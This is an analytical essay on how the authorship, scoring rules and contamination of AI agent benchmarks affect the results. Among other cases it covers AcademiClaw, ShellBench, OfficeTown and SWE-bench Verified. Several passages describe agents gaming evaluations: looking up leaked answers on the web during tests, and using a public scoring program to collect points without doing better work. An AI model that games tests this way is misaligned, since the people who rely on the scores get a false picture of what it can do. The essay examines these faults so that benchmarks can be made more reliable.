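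The results also come from a single company in an industry with unusually long and numerous documents. The choice of files probably matters less when there is little to search through, as in a student's homework folder that contains only a problem sheet and some starter code.

Hua and Lian recommend that benchmark builders report how they selected files and, where possible, test a second builder's selection. Researchers could extend their study to students fairly cheaply, since the tasks, criteria and agents already exist. Students could pick files for the same eight tasks, and researchers could run the agents many times on each selection, which would also show how much results vary when the files are identical. The original study cost about $18,000, most of it for 110 hours of experts' time.

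Differences in the number of files supplied are a likely source of false conclusions about the effect of authorship. APEX-Agents and ShellBench typically give agents well over a hundred files, while GDPval supplies a few chosen files or none. If agents did worse on an expert-written benchmark with hundreds of files than on a student-written one with three, the need to search the files could alone explain a gap of several points.

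## Who writes the scoring rules

For each AcademiClaw task, a student drafted the program that scores the agent's work. The program divides 100 points among three to six aspects of the work, each with its own weight and method of checking. Some checks run the agent's code or search a file for particular terms. Others use GPT-5.2 as a judge to assess a report or a picture. Two students could easily write programs that give the same work different results, with one passing it and the other failing it.

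The scoring program for the black-hole visualisation gives 10 points for delivering the right files, 15 for using the expected graphics components, 25 for the physics in the code, 25 for controls that work in a browser, and 25 for resemblance to reference images. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 61 of the 75 points for the first four parts and 10 of the 25 for resemblance, for a total of 71, four points below the pass mark. If resemblance had counted for 15 points and the other parts for 85, the same work would have scored 75.1 and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 would also have passed. Neither weighting is obviously better, since a film-maker might care most about the picture and a physics teacher about the physics.

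### Identical scores in AcademiClaw

On a typical AcademiClaw task, the six models' scores have a standard deviation of seven or eight points. On a few tasks, all or most of the models get almost the same score.

| Task | Opus | Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Qwen | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging machine-learning models | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Debugging a web application | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
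| Investigating a security breach | 65 | 65 | 64 | 64 | 65 | 63 |
| Implementing a learning algorithm (DQN) | 50 | 49 | 49 | 94 | 49 | 49 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the six scores of 25 to gaps in the models' abilities, as they do the scores of 23 to 27 on a chemistry olympiad. Six identical scores are unlikely to be luck, but a fault in the scoring program could also produce them. For example, if the program can't start the web application because the marking environment lacks a package, every agent loses the same points, however good its repairs are.

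The models may still have deserved their scores. If the application had four bugs worth 25 points each and all six models fixed only the most obvious one, each would have earned exactly 25. Similarly, the scores of 70 could come from a difficult 30-point component that no model completed.

The identical totals suggest that these two programs rely on a few coarse checks, or that some component gives every answer the same mark. If the model judge had graded much of the work, small differences in its marks would probably have given at least two of the models different totals. AcademiClaw also uses a fixed fallback method when the judge is unavailable, which might give the same mark to quite different work.

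AcademiClaw's review could easily have missed a ceiling of this kind. The team checked that each program gave consistent scores when it marked the same work again, but a program that gave everything 70 would pass that check. A better check would be to mark a solution known to be correct and see whether it gets full marks, but the template for student submissions doesn't ask for one. The scoring programs are public, so anyone who can complete these two tasks could run this check.

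Even if both programs are faulty, the comparison between models would barely change. If all six models should have passed the model-merging task, every pass rate would rise by 1.25 points and the gaps between them would stay the same.

The DQN task matters more for the ranking. Gemini scored 94 and five other models scored 49 or 50, so the others missed some part of the scoring program worth about 45 points. Perhaps only Gemini's code learned properly, or perhaps the others saved their results somewhere the program didn't check. Without this task, Gemini and GPT-5.4 would be tied, with 34 passes each out of 79.

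### Four ways to score a dinner recommendation

A developer wrote ShellBench's dinner task and the nine criteria for marking it. Koc and colleagues report the results of 846 attempts, nine for each pairing of model and harness. The agents chose the right restaurant, Kesar Kitchen, in almost all of the attempts, but only about a quarter passed. Another 518 met every criterion except the one requiring the note to name its sources.

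| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose the right restaurant | 828 of 846 (97.9%) |
| Met the eight criteria other than naming sources | 738 of 846 (87.2%) |
| Met all nine criteria (ShellBench's rule) | 220 of 846 (26.0%) |
| Average share of the nine criteria met | Between 80% and 92% |

The last row is a range because Koc and colleagues don't report how many criteria the remaining 108 attempts met. If they met none, the average is

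(220 + 518 × 8/9) / 846 = 80.4%

and if they all met eight, it is 91.8%.

The first rule measures whether agents can find the right restaurant among conflicting records. The second also requires the note to be safe and useful to someone who trusts it, for instance by respecting two people's allergies and not revealing a friend's private message. ShellBench's own rule also requires that the reader can check the decision against the files. Partial credit measures how much of the developer's list a typical attempt completes, but with equal weights, a missing filename loses as much credit as a dangerous meal.

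The strict rule is defensible because the user asks for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". But to pass, the agent's note must name five records: the group chat, a calendar entry, a spreadsheet of past bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. The criterion checks for the files the developer considers decisive, which may differ from the files the agent used. The booking confirmation already shows that the voucher is valid that evening and gives the minimum spend, so an agent could reasonably rely on it, omit the voucher list and fail, though the list does add the size of the discount.

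The 518 failures are also hard to interpret. The agents may have missed some of the records, or read them and left them out because the request also asked for a concise note. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the counts can't distinguish between these explanations. ShellBench has 87 such criteria across 77 of its tasks, so the question matters for many tasks besides the dinner one.

AcademiClaw's pass mark of 75% would make the dinner task look easy. If the task's nine criteria had equal weight, an attempt could miss two and still pass, so at least 87% of attempts would pass. If AcademiClaw instead required full marks, only four of its 480 attempts would pass. All four were on the stock-trading exercise and none was by a Claude model, so the two leading models, both Claude, would drop to joint last. AcademiClaw's programs weren't designed around full marks, so this wouldn't be a sensible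 way to rank the models, but it shows how much a published pass rate depends on the pass mark.

When an agent must meet every criterion, the number of criteria also affects how often it passes. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass a task with five criteria 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but a task with 13 criteria only 51% of the time. ShellBench's rubrics range from five to 13 criteria, so a thorough developer can make a task much harder to pass without changing the request.

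### What experts changed in OfficeTown

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger reviews of how experts would change rubrics. The benchmark has 406 tasks from simulated offices, in which language models play the staff and delegate work to assistants. In one task, the agent must explain three accounting differences that total $1,117.50. The rubric checks the arithmetic and whether the agent leaves a difference open when the records needed to explain it are missing.

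A language model drafted the rubrics, and a separate model-based check screened them for errors. Then 71 experts from eight professional fields reviewed them. The review records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, and include 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split a criterion. If each recommendation concerned a different criterion, the experts wanted to change about 12% of the criteria.

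The low percentage could mean that the drafts were mostly good, but reviewers facing about 31 criteria per task may also have let many mediocre ones through. Reviewers could also suggest missing requirements, which may be where expertise helps most. The 3,842 recommendations don't include these suggestions, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many the experts made.

The final rubrics are much shorter, with about 12 criteria per task. The experts made fewer than four recommendations per task, so their recommendations probably explain only a small part of the reduction. Wei and colleagues later selected tasks and criteria using trial results from several models, and note that this adaptation didn't involve another round of human review. "Reviewed by experts" is accurate for 394 of the 406 tasks, but the experts didn't approve the finished rubrics.

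Experts also rated the importance of each criterion. In the weighted score, a critical criterion starts with a weight of 25, a major one with 13, a minor one with 7 and an optional one with 3. These weights separate work that a client can't use from work that needs some polishing.

The choice between weighted scores and complete passes reversed the order of two models.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
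|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all required criteria met | 50.7% | 39.4% |
| Judged tasks with no critical criterion missed | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| Average weighted score | 67.5 | 76.1 |

Opus completes more tasks, but Terra satisfies more of the requirements on average. If passed tasks earn nearly full credit, Opus earned about a third of the available credit on the tasks it failed, and Terra earned about 60% on the tasks it failed. Some of Opus's low scores may come from evaluation errors, which count as zero. With 406 tasks, both gaps are too large to be plausibly due to chance in task selection. On this evidence, an employer who wants finished work should probably prefer Opus, while one who plans to correct everything anyway might prefer Terra.

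These results come from the same attempts and criteria, so the reversal has nothing to do with who wrote the tasks. Wei and colleagues could isolate the experts' effect by rescoring the stored attempts with the pre-review criteria.

### Automatic marks and human judgement

Even people who know the work well can write tests that cover only part of it. In August 2025, *Research Update* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 issues from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the maintainers' tests, and 38% of its runs passed them.

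METR then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core function that those tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the average issue had originally taken.

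Four submissions are too few to show that code which passes tests is never usable. Even if a quarter of all such code were mergeable, METR could easily have found none in a sample that small. The two projects also have unusually high standards, the reviewers weren't the maintainers, and the harness was basic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly two years old, so current agents may do much better. But the cause of the discrepancy is likely to persist. Maintainers write tests to check that code works and presumably rely on human review for the rest, so a benchmark that uses only their tests leaves out what they check in review.

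Koc and colleagues made a newer comparison for ShellBench, using a model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of tests. People marked a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 decisions, but confirmed a larger share of its passes than of its fails.

| Judge's verdict | Decisions | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 198 | 186 (94%) |
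| Fail | 80 | 64 (80%) |

On safety criteria, they confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 fails.

Because one failed criterion fails the whole attempt, 90% agreement on criteria could mean considerably less agreement on which attempts pass. If an attempt fails on a single criterion, there may be a one-in-five chance that a person would have passed it. If a task has seven criteria, 6% of the judge's passes are wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of the passing attempts include at least one criterion that a person would have failed. These estimates are rough because nobody marked whole attempts.

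Lu and colleagues tested AcademiClaw's judge on 25 pieces of work and found a correlation of 0.91 between its marks and those of human experts. The judge therefore seems to rank work much as experts do, but its marks could still be consistently too high or too low. Adding ten points to every mark would leave the correlation unchanged but could turn a fail into a pass on AcademiClaw.

### Faults in earlier benchmarks

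Researchers have often made mistakes in their own scoring rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed methods for determining whether an agent had succeeded. It also found that agents could pass some tasks without doing the work.

They found large errors in both directions. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors, checked each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Some programs passed that would have failed under other conditions, which inflated the reported share of correct programs by about 31 points. In OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section no longer worked properly because websites had changed since the benchmark's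 release. This lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of about 33 points. They don't report repairing KernelBench or OSWorld, so the figures for those two describe the versions available in 2025.

Catching these faults would have taken two different checks. Scoring a correct solution can expose a rule that is too strict, including one that has broken since release. Finding a rule that is too lenient requires plausible wrong solutions, which take more thought to write. An author who tests a scoring program only on the intended answer will probably miss errors like KernelBench's.

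### Which faults depend on the author?

Students, developers and researchers have all written rules that reject reasonable work. The answer key for a student's law question in QuestBench required an outdated name for a crime, ShellBench's developer required five particular records, and OSWorld's checks depended on old web page layouts. Tests that check too little are also common. The maintainers in METR's study knew their software well, but their tests covered only part of what a usable contribution needs.

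The benchmark's organisers, rather than the task's author, usually set the rule for passing. AcademiClaw applies the same pass mark of 75 to every student's task, and ShellBench requires agents to meet each developer's criteria in full. In OfficeTown, the choice of measure reversed the order of two models. Some of the apparent difference between student-written and expert-written benchmarks therefore probably comes from their organisers' scoring rules.

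Unreliable marking programs are the fault most plausibly linked to students, since scoring defects caused 57 of AcademiClaw's 150 rejections. But no comparable count exists for professionals or engineers working under the same rules, and Zhu and colleagues' audit suggests that experienced researchers also find this work difficult. Most of ShellBench's tasks require named sources, but this may be typical only of the project rather than of developers in general, because its developers followed strict instructions for writing rubrics.

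The author's background probably matters most for deciding what belongs in a rubric and how serious each omission is. Most people can tell that a restaurant is closed, but it may take an accountant to notice that a balanced total lacks supporting evidence. In a weighted rubric, an expert can make more serious omissions lower the score more, while under an all-or-nothing rule the expert can only choose the requirements.

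## Contamination of public tasks and authors shared with training data

The programs that score AcademiClaw's tasks are public on GitHub, and the bug fixes used in SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. An agent may therefore pass a task partly because its model was trained on the answer or something close to it, which researchers call contamination. How likely contamination is depends a good deal on where the task's author got the material.

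### Four routes

A model can get this kind of help in four ways:

- **Task exposure.** The model's training data include the task and its answer.
- **Source exposure.** The task is new, but the training data include the material it came from, such as a competition problem with a published solution.
- **Search-time exposure.** The agent finds the answer on the web during the test.
- **Shared authors.** The model has trained on other tasks by the same people. It hasn't seen the answers, but it may have learned what these people tend to ask for and reward.

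The table applies the four routes to one benchmark for each kind of author.

| Benchmark | Task exposure | Source exposure | Search-time exposure | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (users) | Shown for some tasks | Almost certain | Possible if the agent is online | Possible, since some training sets imitate its format |
| AcademiClaw (students) | Possible for models trained after its release | Likely for olympiad problems and standard coursework | Possible, since agents had a browser | No evidence |
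| GDPval (experts) | Possible for the 220 public tasks | Less likely for private work files | Possible for the public tasks | Possible if the same experts write training tasks |
| ShellBench (developers) | Possible for the tasks it releases | Unlikely, since developers invented the files | Possible for the tasks it releases | Plausible, given its supplier's other work |

Source exposure isn't always a flaw in the test. A programmer who knows Django, a toolkit for building websites, will fix a Django bug faster than a newcomer, and an employer would value that. The exposure becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how the agent would do on a company's private code.

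### Fresher bug reports

One way to look for contamination is to test agents on bug reports too recent to be in their training data. In an early attempt, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,319 issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025 and used an automated system to build a working environment for each. The same pairings of agent and model consistently did worse on these issues than on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues suggested that models may be overfitting to the older tasks.

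That may be true, but the two sets differ in more than age. The new issues came from 93 Python projects instead of 12. Software developers had also screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear issues and unfair tests, while the newer set relied on automatic checks. Harder or more poorly specified tasks could explain some of the lower scores.

### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by disguising SWE-bench Verified's tasks while keeping their bugs and tests. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, functions and classes, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Software translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the researchers could still use the original tests to check the result.

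| Model | Original | Only names changed | All four changes | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. Rewording the issue didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. The new names caused most of the drop in scores. In one Django task, the agent's action count rose from 37 to 217, although it submitted the same fix.

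The drop could have three causes. A model may have memorized the particular fix, it may have learned Django in general, or it may benefit from sensible names. In the disguised code, a class called QuerySet could become LedgerSuite, a name that would mislead a human programmer too.

To rule out the last explanation, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is useful evidence, but with so few passes, any drop would have been small. If the disguise had lowered the log-odds of passing as much as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate would have fallen to about 11.6%, which is only six fewer passes. Chance could just about hide a difference of that size, and Chen and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

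GPT-5.4-mini passes 46.8% of the old tasks and 17.3% of the new ones, a gap of about 30 points. The disguise removes only 11 points of that gap. Unless the disguise leaves most of the model's memory of the old tasks intact, much of the gap must come from something other than memory, probably the new tasks being harder.

Chen and colleagues also tested models' memory directly by giving them a task's ID and fragments of the issue, without access to the code. People then judged whether the replies contained specific details missing from the prompt. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of tasks. Often the detail may have been only the name of the right file, which a model could produce from general familiarity with the project. But each model recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18% of tasks.

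The disguise mostly lowers agents' scores by similar amounts, so it has little effect on comparisons between them. The three models that attempted all 500 tasks lost between 6 and 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini went from leading GPT-5.1 by 2 points to trailing it by less than a point, but that change is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The faults turned out to be a good way to detect the contamination.

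OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious problems in about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, tests for the code checker Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails.

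A model that doesn't remember the fix should therefore rarely pass such a task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If memory accounts for all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score on a benchmark where the best score was then 80.9%.

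The Django case looks like source exposure. The model seems to have known the project's release notes, which it could have learned without seeing the benchmark. A developer who follows Django might have guessed the same parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 supplied a new condition almost exactly as the developers had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but this is weaker evidence, because the fix deleted that comment and the model could have learned it from older copies of the project.

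These examples show that all three companies' models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Olympiad problems and coursework

AcademiClaw's tasks differ in how public their sources are. Its mathematics and linguistics tasks use problems from CMO 2024 and IOL 2025, two olympiads whose problems and solutions circulate online. Other tasks are standard exercises, and students often post their answers to these. A task built from a student's own project is less likely to have a near-identical public version.

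The models did badly on the olympiads. They averaged 28.3 out of 100 on the mathematics and 17.3 on the linguistics. It's tempting to conclude that they hadn't seen the solutions, but the scores can't show that. A published score is a sum:

observed score = score without exposure + effect of exposure

A mathematics score of 28 could be 28 points from reasoning and none from memory, or 10 from reasoning and 18 from memory. A model may also have read a solution during training but been unable to reproduce it, or have reproduced it in a form that the scoring program rejected. On the linguistics task, four models scored 5 and the other two scored 40 and 44. Those two may have remembered a solution or reasoned better, and the four scores of 5 may just be credit for delivering a file.

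Low scores are what one would expect from models facing hard problems they hadn't seen, so such scores aren't evidence of contamination. To distinguish reasoning from recall, researchers need a version of the task that the model can't have seen. For the linguistics problems, they could respell the unfamiliar languages with different letters and keep the grammatical rules, much as Chen and colleagues renamed the code. A model that was reasoning should do about as well on the respelled problems.

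The coursework results are just as hard to interpret. The two tasks with the highest averages, 94.7 and 93.0, appear to be textbook algorithm exercises, which could be easy, familiar or both. The five reinforcement-learning exercises also have many public implementations, but they average only 70, compared with 66 for the whole benchmark, so any benefit from exposure was too small to stand out.

Each task's description file is supposed to document the sources of its third-party material, which makes a simple first check for contamination possible. Researchers could sort the tasks by whether a solution was online before a model's training ended, then compare how different models do on the two groups. Differences in difficulty between the groups would still confound the comparison, but less so if some of the models were trained too early to have seen the material.

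### What publication does to later scores

Models trained before AcademiClaw came out could have had its sources in their training data, but not the finished tasks. Later models could have had both, because Lu and colleagues released the requests, files and scoring programs. Some of those programs compare the agent's work with a reference solution.

A scoring program can be more useful to a model than a worked answer, because it shows what earns points. An agent that had read the scoring program for the black-hole visualisation could include every graphics component and button the program checks for, and gain points without improving the physics.

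An agent might be able to use these files without having trained on them. Lu and colleagues hid the scoring program while the agent worked, but they gave the agent a browser, and one of their two lists of its tools includes web search. Unless a later tester blocks GitHub, an agent could look up the public copy. The original team recorded every tool call, so it could check whether any of the first six models had opened a page of olympiad solutions.

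If a new model scores 75% on AcademiClaw, some of its lead over the 55% from May 2026 could come from exposure to its tasks. Rerunning the old models wouldn't fix this, because they would still lack any exposure the new one had.

### Finding answers during the test

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The benchmark depends on web access, so its answers can appear in the search results. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes the answers spreading through papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations, and *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) treats the benchmark as compromised.

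The known effect on scores is small. After improving its leak detection, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. Their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of which were still correct on the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The single-agent results also contained leaks that the original detection had missed, so some leaks may remain.

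Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. Although experts wrote the exam's questions, other people had uploaded copies with answers to Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets. Three search agents from the company Perplexity found these copies for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points, equivalent to only about half a point on the whole exam.

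Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in the same study. If some agents find leaked answers and others don't, exposure during search changes the differences between agents' scores as well as the overall level of the scores.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers six sets of medical questions, shows a larger difference between agents. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a set based on medical exams. By the paper's counts, Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba, found the answers to under 3% of the MedQA questions. Tongyi found answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that also comes from exams, but to less than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Exam questions circulate on revision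 websites, as coursework does, so tasks that students take from their courses may be similarly easy to look up.

Wang and colleagues report that search-time exposure inflates scores by up to 4%, but this figure may be unreliable. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which Tongyi scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions whose search results included no suspicious web address. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The questions with and without suspicious addresses may also have differed in difficulty, and with so few questions the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

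Testers can cut the agent off from the web, block known addresses, or give it a frozen collection of pages. A frozen collection also lets outsiders repeat the test exactly, but the test then doesn't measure how well an agent copes with the live web. A blocklist keeps the test realistic but blocks only the copies that somebody has found. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the agents' searches and the pages they visited, which would at least let others look for the rest.

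### When the same people write training tasks

A model can also score higher by using information about who wrote a task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) on three sets of language questions in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified each example's writer, and they could identify the most productive writers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples by writers whose work was not in their training data. The researchers recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

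Those models were tiny by current standards, and the examples were a sentence or two long. A writer might, for instance, use the word "not" mostly in false statements. Agent tasks contain far more material, and a developer's habits could show up in the traps they hide in a folder or the requirements they put in a rubric.

Parsewave, the company whose developers built ShellBench's tasks, has used the same method "to create RL tasks for leading AI labs", according to Koc and colleagues. Reinforcement learning (RL) on those tasks would teach a model to satisfy rubrics like ShellBench's if the tasks included such rubrics.

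Little else is public. Koc and colleagues don't name the labs, say which models trained on the tasks, or say whether the same developers wrote both the training and test tasks. There is no evidence that any lab received any of the 100 test tasks. The idea that a model gains from Parsewave's training tasks is reasonable, but it is a conjecture.

On the dinner task, for example, a model that had learned to list every relevant file could raise its pass rate from 26% to as much as 87% without getting any better at choosing restaurants. Listing sources is a useful habit, so some of the gain would be real, but it would overstate how much the model had improved at errands that someone else wrote.

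Authors shared with training data could explain the reversal between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ShellBench and EverydayBench, but so could GPT-6.1 Sol's role in building and judging ShellBench, or the many other differences between the two benchmarks. The results alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

An experiment could settle it. Researchers would train one copy of an open model on tasks from developers in group A and another copy on tasks from group B, then test both copies on new tasks from each group. With s_AB as the score of the copy trained on A's tasks and tested on B's,

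home advantage = [(s_AA − s_AB) − (s_BA − s_BB)] / 2

Suppose the first copy scores 60 on A's tasks and 50 on B's, and the second scores 54 and 52. The home advantage is (10 − 2)/2, or 4 points. Any difference in difficulty between A's and B's tasks cancels out, as does any difference in how much the two copies learned overall.

Expert-written benchmarks could have the same problem if one company recruits professionals to write both tests and training tasks. For user-derived tasks, Zhang and colleagues list SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 synthetic tasks in SWE-bench's style. A model trained on such a collection learns the test's format even if it never sees a test question. Nobody has reported training tasks written by AcademiClaw's students, but the released tasks could become training data for future models.

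### Private tests

Every remedy for contamination makes some kind of outside checking harder. Keeping the tasks secret is the most direct remedy. OpenAI recommends privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, but admits that this approach takes a lot of resources.

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outside teams found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, and anyone can investigate AcademiClaw's six identical scores of 25 because its programs are public. With a private test, readers have to trust the organisation that runs it, which may also sell one of the models being tested.

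Even a private test isn't completely private, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the request and files to the company that runs it. Secrecy then depends on that company's promise not to train on them. Keeping tasks secret also doesn't solve the problem of shared authors, since a supplier can keep every test task private and still sell similar ones for training.

OpenAI suggests protecting tasks posted online with passwords and canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter a file out of their training data. People can still inspect tasks protected in these ways, but the protections fail if someone ignores the marker or reposts the files without it.

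### Dated tasks

A benchmark can instead keep replacing its tasks. Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates, and *EvoBrowseComp* offers 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that software generates from live web pages. Outsiders can inspect all of these tasks, but if they repeat a test on a newer model, its training data may already include the old tasks. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because a lower score could mean that the new tasks are harder.

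Generating tasks automatically also changes who writes them. People wrote BrowseComp's questions, but software writes the questions in its renewable successor. If the two benchmarks give different results, the cause could be less contamination, the different kind of author, or both. New GitHub issues avoid this problem because users still write them, though a model that knows Django has an advantage even on a new Django issue.

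### Releasing some of the tasks

ShellBench plans to release 20 of its 100 tasks. Google's Kaggle team has already run the public tasks and helped to verify early results. Outsiders can read those tasks and their rubrics, but they can't replay the published attempts without further records. Even Koc and colleagues could reproduce the published pass rates from their archived results for only 79 of the 94 pairings of model and harness.

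How much 20 tasks reveal depends on how common a fault is. If ten of the 100 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one task were faulty, the chance would be 20%.

The split could also help detect contamination. If later models improve much more on the 20 public tasks than on the 80 private ones, exposure is a likely reason. However, if the improvement from one model to the next varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(1/20 + 1/80), or 7.5 points. Only a gap of at least about 15 points would then be clear. Averaging over several models would reduce this error somewhat.

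### New students every year

The natural remedy for AcademiClaw is to ask a new class for tasks each year and publish them only after testing. Outsiders would have to wait, but they would eventually see all the tasks, which a permanently private test doesn't allow.

If next year's class gets the same operating-systems lab, some of the new students may submit an exercise that is already public. To avoid this, the course would need new assignments, or the organisers could recruit from other universities, which Lu and colleagues already hope to do. Even then, the same instructors and reviewers might shape the tasks in similar ways each year, and a model trained on earlier years' tasks could learn those patterns.

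Each class would also write a different test. Next year's students will probably have better agents, so the problems that defeat those agents will probably be harder. To compare results across years, the organisers would have to run some of the same models on both years' tasks, including at least one too old to have trained on either set. They would also need enough willing students each year, since the first 80 tasks came from 230 unpaid submissions.
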